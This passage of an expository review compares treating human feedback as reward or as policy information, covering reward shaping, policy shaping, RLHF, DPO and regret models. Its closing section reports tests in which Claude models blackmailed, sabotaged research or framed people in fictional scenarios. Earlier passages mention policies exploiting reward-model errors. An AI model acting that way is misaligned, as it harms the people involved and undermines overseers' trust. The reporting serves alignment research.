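Their simulations show that errors can reverse the ranking. When a simulated trainer gave random advice at every step of pole balancing, all four methods did worse than ordinary Q-learning, and control sharing never learned the task. When 51% of the advice was correct, reward shaping did slightly better than Q-learning. The researchers report that action biasing and control sharing did far worse than the other two methods with such error-prone advice.

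A likely reason is that reward shaping averages the advice before acting on it. Yu and colleagues coded the advised action as +10 and every other action as −10. If the advice is right 51% of the time and there are two actions, the correct one receives an average of

0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 10 = 0.2

and the wrong one −0.2. Over many updates, a reward-shaping agent can learn from this small difference. Their action-based methods applied each piece of advice as it arrived, so nearly half of it pushed the cart the wrong way. An agent that counts labels before it acts, as Advise does, should also benefit from averaging. The weakness therefore seems to lie in trusting individual messages too much, not in using feedback to choose actions.

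Averaging protects an agent from mistakes only if the designer keeps the reward small. When Yu and colleagues raised it from 10 to 100, even a few mistakes badly harmed reward shaping and Q augmentation. They therefore proposed an agent that switches between the four methods from game to game, based on how much task reward each earns. This agent did better than any single method with the volunteers in Pac-Man. It used action biasing most of the time, and they think its occasional use of the other methods limited the damage from wrong advice.

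### Neural networks and harder tasks

Najar and Chetouani's survey cites three studies, Knox and Stone's 2012 experiments, Griffith and colleagues' tests, and Ho and colleagues' experiments with cartoon dogs, and on that basis they concluded that policy shaping performs better overall. But the dog experiments had no task reward to combine with the feedback, and the other two studies covered only four small tasks. The agents in all four tasks also learned action values, which made it easy to add a bonus to those values when choosing an action.

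*Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) extends Advise to neural networks. In a small world, an agent can count the labels for each action in each state, but in a continuous one it may never see the same state twice. The agent therefore trains a network to predict whether an action is right, using an error measure that accounts for the trainer's consistency.

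They tested it on a simulated two-jointed arm against DQN-TAMER, which chooses actions by weighing predicted feedback against a deep Q-network's action values. Because tuning would take too much of people's time, they ran each method with 100 randomly chosen settings. The table shows the average change in total reward compared with the same Q-network without feedback.

| Correct labels | Policy shaping | DQN-TAMER |
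|---|---|---|
| 100% | +16% | +5% |
| 75% | +4% | +1% |
| 60% | −2% | −6% |

With a program again acting as the trainer, policy shaping was significantly better than both alternatives when all labels were correct. When only 60% were correct, DQN-TAMER was significantly worse than learning without feedback, while policy shaping was not. After the researchers tuned both methods, DQN-TAMER did slightly better than policy shaping at 60%, but the difference could be due to chance. Both methods affect the choice of action, so these results support modelling the trainer's errors rather than adding feedback at any particular point in the algorithm.

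Some recent results with human trainers favour reward. Ji and Chen cite earlier work in which using live human scores directly as a frequent reward gave superior performance in difficult tasks where the agent learned from images. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), an agent controlled a seven-jointed robot arm among obstacles and received extra reward based on brain signals that occur when people notice an error. It learned faster than an agent given only the task reward, which was rare. With some weights on the extra reward, it also succeeded more often, which fits Knox and Stone's finding that reward shaping is sensitive to the weight. Reward shaping can therefore work in much harder tasks than Mountain Car, but the brain-signal comparison was with an agent that had no human feedback, so it doesn't rank the two routes.

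Advice about actions can also be useful in a longer task, even when it is seriously flawed. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, had a language model write a program that advises an agent on a task with a delayed reward. The agent has to find a key, unlock a door, put the key down and fetch a box from the next room. It explores with probability ε, and half of its exploratory moves are random while the other half follow the program. If ε is 0.4, for example, the agent follows its own best estimate 60% of the time, follows the program 20% of the time and moves at random 20% of the time. As ε falls during training, the agent follows the program less often, much as in control sharing.

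The researchers replaced one or two of the program's eight skills, such as finding the key or unlocking the door, with random moves. The agent still learned faster than one without advice, but the researchers had also initialised its values with an estimate of how promising each situation was. This estimate was the same for every action in a situation, so it guided the agent towards promising situations without favouring the program's mistaken actions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the tolerance for error came from following the advice only occasionally. Random moves are also a mild kind of error, since it would be harder to recover from a program that consistently moved away from the key.

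Policy-gradient learners may need an alternative to control sharing, or a modified form of it, because Plisnier and colleagues found that PPO failed to learn properly when directives overrode its choices. *MIRA* (2026) describes an agent that adds a language model's guidance to its estimate of each action's advantage, which affects the policy update instead of the immediate choice. The guidance fades over time so that the task reward determines the final policy. This contradicts Knox and Stone's advice not to change the updates, although they were writing about updates to action values, which an agent has to unlearn if they are wrong.

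A designer who cares most about the final policy might prefer potential-based rewards, even though they had the least effect in 2010. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses a language model's scores for each state as the potential, so wrong scores can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. This guarantee doesn't limit the delay, so an agent with badly wrong scores could still run out of training time before it finds that policy.

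## The same choice in training language models

Developers who train language models also have to decide whether to treat human feedback as a reward or as information about the policy. People compare two answers to the same request, called a prompt, and pick the better one. The developer can fit a reward function to these choices and train the model to maximize it, or use the choices to adjust the model directly. Here the prompt is the state, a whole answer is the action, and the model is the policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible answer.

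### A reward fitted to comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the reward approach to simulated robots and Atari games. Their agents needed too much practice for people to judge all of it live, as trainers had done with TAMER and COACH. The researchers instead showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips and asked which was better. A neural network, the *reward model*, learned to predict these choices, and its scores served as the agent's reward.

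The Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, connects scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A gap of 1 gives 73%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the choices people made are as probable as possible. For a clip, the score is the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps.

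With 700 human comparisons per task, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. Results on Atari were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game *Enduro*, the agent outperformed one that learned from the real score, because people preferred clips that showed any progress towards passing other cars. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

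Training a language model this way usually starts with a *reference model* that has already learned from example answers. Developers collect comparisons, fit a reward model, and then use reinforcement learning, typically PPO, to maximise

average r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the model's own answers, so it grows as the model moves away from the reference. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to the ones people compared.

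### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from a known solution to the objective above. For any reward r, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

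r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β ln Z(x) cancels. What remains is a prediction of human choices that contains no reward model:

P(A over B) = σ(β ln[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β ln[π(B)/π_ref(B)])

DPO adjusts the policy to maximize the probability of the recorded choices under this formula. The quantity β ln(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward, which is positive for answers that are more likely under the policy than under the reference model.

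Suppose there are only two possible answers, the reference model gives A 20% and B 80%, and β = 0.5. One person prefers A. Training starts from the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted chance of this choice is 50%. The gradient raises the model's preference for A and lowers its preference for B by the same amount:

β × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

With a learning rate of 1, the probability of A rises from 20% to 29%. The implicit rewards are now 0.19 for A and −0.06 for B, so the predicted chance that the person chooses A is 56%. If the developer uses the comparison again, the preferences move by 0.22 instead of 0.25. DPO therefore makes smaller changes as the model learns to rank the two answers correctly.

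Now suppose many people compare the two answers and 73% prefer A. A reward model would score A one point above B. The best policy for that reward gives A a weight of 0.2 × e² = 1.48 and B a weight of 0.8, so A has a probability of 65%. DPO reaches the same policy, because

0.5 × [ln(0.65/0.35) − ln(0.2/0.8)] ≈ 1

In this example, "reward" and "policy" are two ways of writing the same thing, as they were for a TAMER agent with γ = 0.

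Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People who compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's preferred DPO's 58% of the time. These results were strong for a much simpler method, but they didn't show how DPO would do on larger models or against a better-tuned PPO.

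### Why equivalent methods give different results

In theory, a reward model seems unnecessary. All its information about human preferences comes from the comparisons it is trained on, so it can lose information but not add any. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training with a reward model produces the same policy as training directly on the comparisons if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

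They then tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. Offline DPO trained only on the original human comparisons. In the online version, the model wrote 25 new summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. Both versions used the same starting model, human data, optimiser and settings. GPT-4o judged the results and clearly preferred the online version, whose win rate stayed 10 to 12 percentage points higher when the researchers varied the amount of data.

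The new summaries alone can't explain this, because a reward model trained only on the old comparisons labeled them. The researchers also checked four other explanations.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO controls its distance from the reference model less well | Used the same penalty in both versions | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make the best policy easier to find | Nearly tripled the data for online training by adding prompts | Almost no improvement |
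| Reward models make better use of varied data | Took all comparisons from one model's summaries | A reward model could still improve the model trained with offline DPO |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | Measured accuracy on familiar answers too | Reward models were already more accurate there, so the cause was still unclear |

Swamy and colleagues instead suggest that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model only has to score finished answers, while a policy has to choose every *token* (a word or part of a word), and each choice depends on everything that could follow it. DPO's implicit reward is therefore closer to a set of action values than to a reward. If neural networks learn simple functions from less data, it's easier to learn a reward first and then search for a policy that suits it. This is a new version of the old argument that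 a reward describes a task more succinctly than a policy does.

They tested the idea on two tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing. The first was to write two-word summaries. The second was to write summaries that were scored by how many words they shared, in order, with a particular human summary. A judge would need to know that human summary, and so could copy it. The online step raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point in the first task and brought no gain in the second.

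The result fits the explanation well, but the two-word task may also have left less room for improvement. This objection is weaker for the word-matching task, where more offline training still raised the score slightly. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

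### Which route wins

Later work has found several ways the equivalence can fail. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the equivalence depends on an implicit assumption, and that DPO optimises a different objective when the assumption is false. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that DPO drops a constraint, so it allows all the solutions of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, here meaning the reward-model route) and some others.

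This can go wrong when there is a third answer. Suppose the reference model also gives an answer C a probability of 1%, and nobody has compared C with anything. DPO's formula depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so it scores a policy of 64% A, 35% B and 1% C the same as one of 6.4% A, 3.5% B and 90.1% C. Reinforcement learning would measure the penalty on the model's own answers, and with β = 0.5 the penalty would be about 1.9 for the second policy, compared with 0.2 for the first. It would also use the reward model's score for C, although that score would be a guess.

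Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show theoretically, in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, that RLHF, DPO and online DPO can each perform best, depending on whether the true reward or the best policy lies outside what the networks can represent. They also construct a case with a sparse reward in which RLHF needs far fewer samples than DPO. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses the benefit of collecting preferences on the current model's answers. As the model improves, its answers become more like those of the best policy, so each new batch of comparisons is more informative. A learner limited to the original model's answers can need exponentially more data.

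Experiments favour an explicit reward or preference model more often than not. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites two 2024 studies in which properly tuned PPO beat DPO. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) found in controlled experiments that the explicit preference model was a key reason why methods that repeatedly collect new answers succeeded. Zhang's method first learns a preference model, then trains the policy offline on that model's predicted probabilities.

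The choice of language model can change which training method ranks higher. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma, two families of openly available models, with DPO and with a direct reward. The table shows how often a judge preferred each trained model to its original version, excluding ties.

| Model and starting point | DPO | Direct reward |
|---|---|---|
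| Qwen, original model | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen, after training on example answers | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemma, original model | 47.1% | 68.4% |
| Gemma, after training on example answers | 54.2% | 75.9% |

DPO did better in only one of the four settings, but that setting had the highest score in the table. These figures compare each trained model with its original, so they are only indirect evidence about how DPO and direct reward would do against each other.

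Model size also affects which method works best. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared methods on school maths problems. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, online reinforcement learning scored 32.5%, slightly below the best offline methods, and cost 46 times as much. With 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 58.0%, ahead of 54.4% for training on examples and 49.8% for DPO, because the larger model produced enough correct solutions to learn from. None of the 20 DPO variants tested was significantly better than the original. But maths answers can be checked without human judgement, so these results are weaker evidence about human feedback.

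A reward model can also make results worse when the policy learns to exploit its errors. *CroCo* (2026) trained models across languages with offline and online DPO, using the same external reward model for both. Offline DPO improved steadily and then held its gains, while online DPO stayed close to where it started. The paper attributes this to online training repeatedly pushing the model towards features the reward model overvalued, whereas offline DPO used the scores only once, to label a fixed set of answers. Offline DPO may therefore be the better choice for a developer with a small budget or an unreliable reward model. A reliable reward model is worth the extra cost when the policy's new answers differ a lot from those in the data.

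### Comparisons as regret

Both routes usually assume that people choose the option with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead compare how far each option departs from the best possible behaviour. They call this departure *regret*. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

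regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)]

where V* is the return from acting as well as possible.

Suppose a robot is five steps from its dock and receives a reward of −1 for each step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the dock, and in another, two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so a model based on summed reward predicts a 50–50 choice. But the first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. A model based on regret predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what they would do.

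To test this, the researchers taught people a delivery game in which a van had to reach its destination without hitting sheep. They kept 1,812 choices from 50 participants who understood the task. Regret predicted these choices better than summed reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, where guessing would give 0.69. The regret model typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 57%, and the summed-reward model about 54%. This advantage was modest, but policies learned with the regret model were more often close to optimal when there was little data.

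Regret is the negative of the *optimal advantage*, which measures an action against the best policy, whereas the advantage in COACH measures it against the agent's current policy. A comparison based on regret therefore stays valid as the agent improves.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) concluded from this argument, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, that if people's choices express regret, a "reward model" fitted to them has learned an advantage. Using an exact optimal advantage as a reward does no harm, because the best action in every state scores zero and all others score less. An agent therefore can't make up for a worse action now with higher scores later, and the best policy is the same for any γ.

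A fitted model is only approximate, and the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't fix where zero is. Scores of 0 for a good answer and −1 for a poor one fit the same choices just as well as scores of 1 and 0. If a developer added up the scores in a conversation, a chatbot scored with 1 and 0 would get 5 points for spreading a solution over five good answers and 1 point for solving the problem immediately. With 0 and −1, it would get 0 either way. Scores of 1 and 0 would therefore reward the chatbot for prolonging the conversation, in the same way that positive rewards can lead an agent to repeat a loop instead of finishing its task.

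Knox and colleagues found the same effect in 1,080 simulated runs on small grids. In 75 of them, treating the learned advantage as a reward gave a different result from picking the highest-scoring action. In 73 of those 75, the total score of the best loop correctly predicted which method would do better.

They point out that developers of early chatbots, including ChatGPT, avoided this problem by scoring each answer separately. This amounts to setting γ = 0 between turns of a conversation, which is odd if the scores are rewards, because later turns matter, but makes sense if they are advantages. The code is the same either way, but the interpretation starts to matter when a developer wants to train a model for a conversation's long-term results and has to decide whether the scores can be added up.

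### Trainers who do not watch the model learn

Comparing two finished answers avoids some of the problems of training a robot live. The person judges a labelled answer, so there is no delay to correct for and no silence to interpret. They also have no reason to praise less as the model improves. But they can't raise their standards, try another kind of feedback or notice that the model has learned the wrong thing from their feedback.

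The people who compare answers have often never seen the model they are helping to train. For summaries, Rafailov and colleagues used human comparisons of outputs from a different, though similarly trained, model. Such comparisons remain true when the model changes, but they become less useful once it stops giving answers like those in the data. Online DPO collects new answers, but in the experiments described above a reward model judges them, so people still don't see what the policy has learned.

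Christiano and colleagues had already shown why this can matter. Their main method collected comparisons throughout training. When they used only comparisons from the beginning, the reward model captured just part of the task. In *Pong*, a table tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly, which a person watching would probably have noticed.

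Data for language models also usually combines the choices of many people who may want different things, whereas Advise assumes a single trainer with one policy in mind. Swamy and colleagues note that the combined choices can form a cycle, with most people preferring answer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can represent this. If each majority is the same size, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score, which loses the preferences altogether.

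### Written principles

Developers can also state what they want, which is direct specification in the strong sense. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. According to *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), the document is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Training has to connect the document's general statements to particular situations, whereas an if-then rule controls a robot's choices directly.

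*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested several ways of doing this on older Claude models. The tests placed a model in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The most direct remedy was to train on thousands of similar situations in which the model behaved well. The researchers compared this with training on conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma.

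| Added training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, keeping only good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | close to zero |

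Showing the right action was therefore much less effective than both showing and explaining it. When the researchers used their RLHF preference model to select examples, the results were worse than the 15% in the table. They think this model was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in such situations. Judgements learned from ordinary conversations did not transfer well to this setting.

The written principles mattered most in preparing the advice. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%. The successful training material was therefore a set of demonstrations derived from principles, and its quality mattered at least as much as its subject.

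Automated audits that covered other problems gave a clearer reason to prefer the advice. Training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on these audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall result on an older version of them, despite having far less training data. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like situations, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

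The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not target the test situations. Training on such documents also improved every measure in a smaller version of the audit, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less often, which suggests they had learned more than its wording.

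This is good evidence that principles can carry over to cases nobody listed in advance, at least in Anthropic's own models and audits. It doesn't show that principles can replace rewards. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards if later training encourages it, and they say developers still need a way to make those rewards consistent with the constitution.
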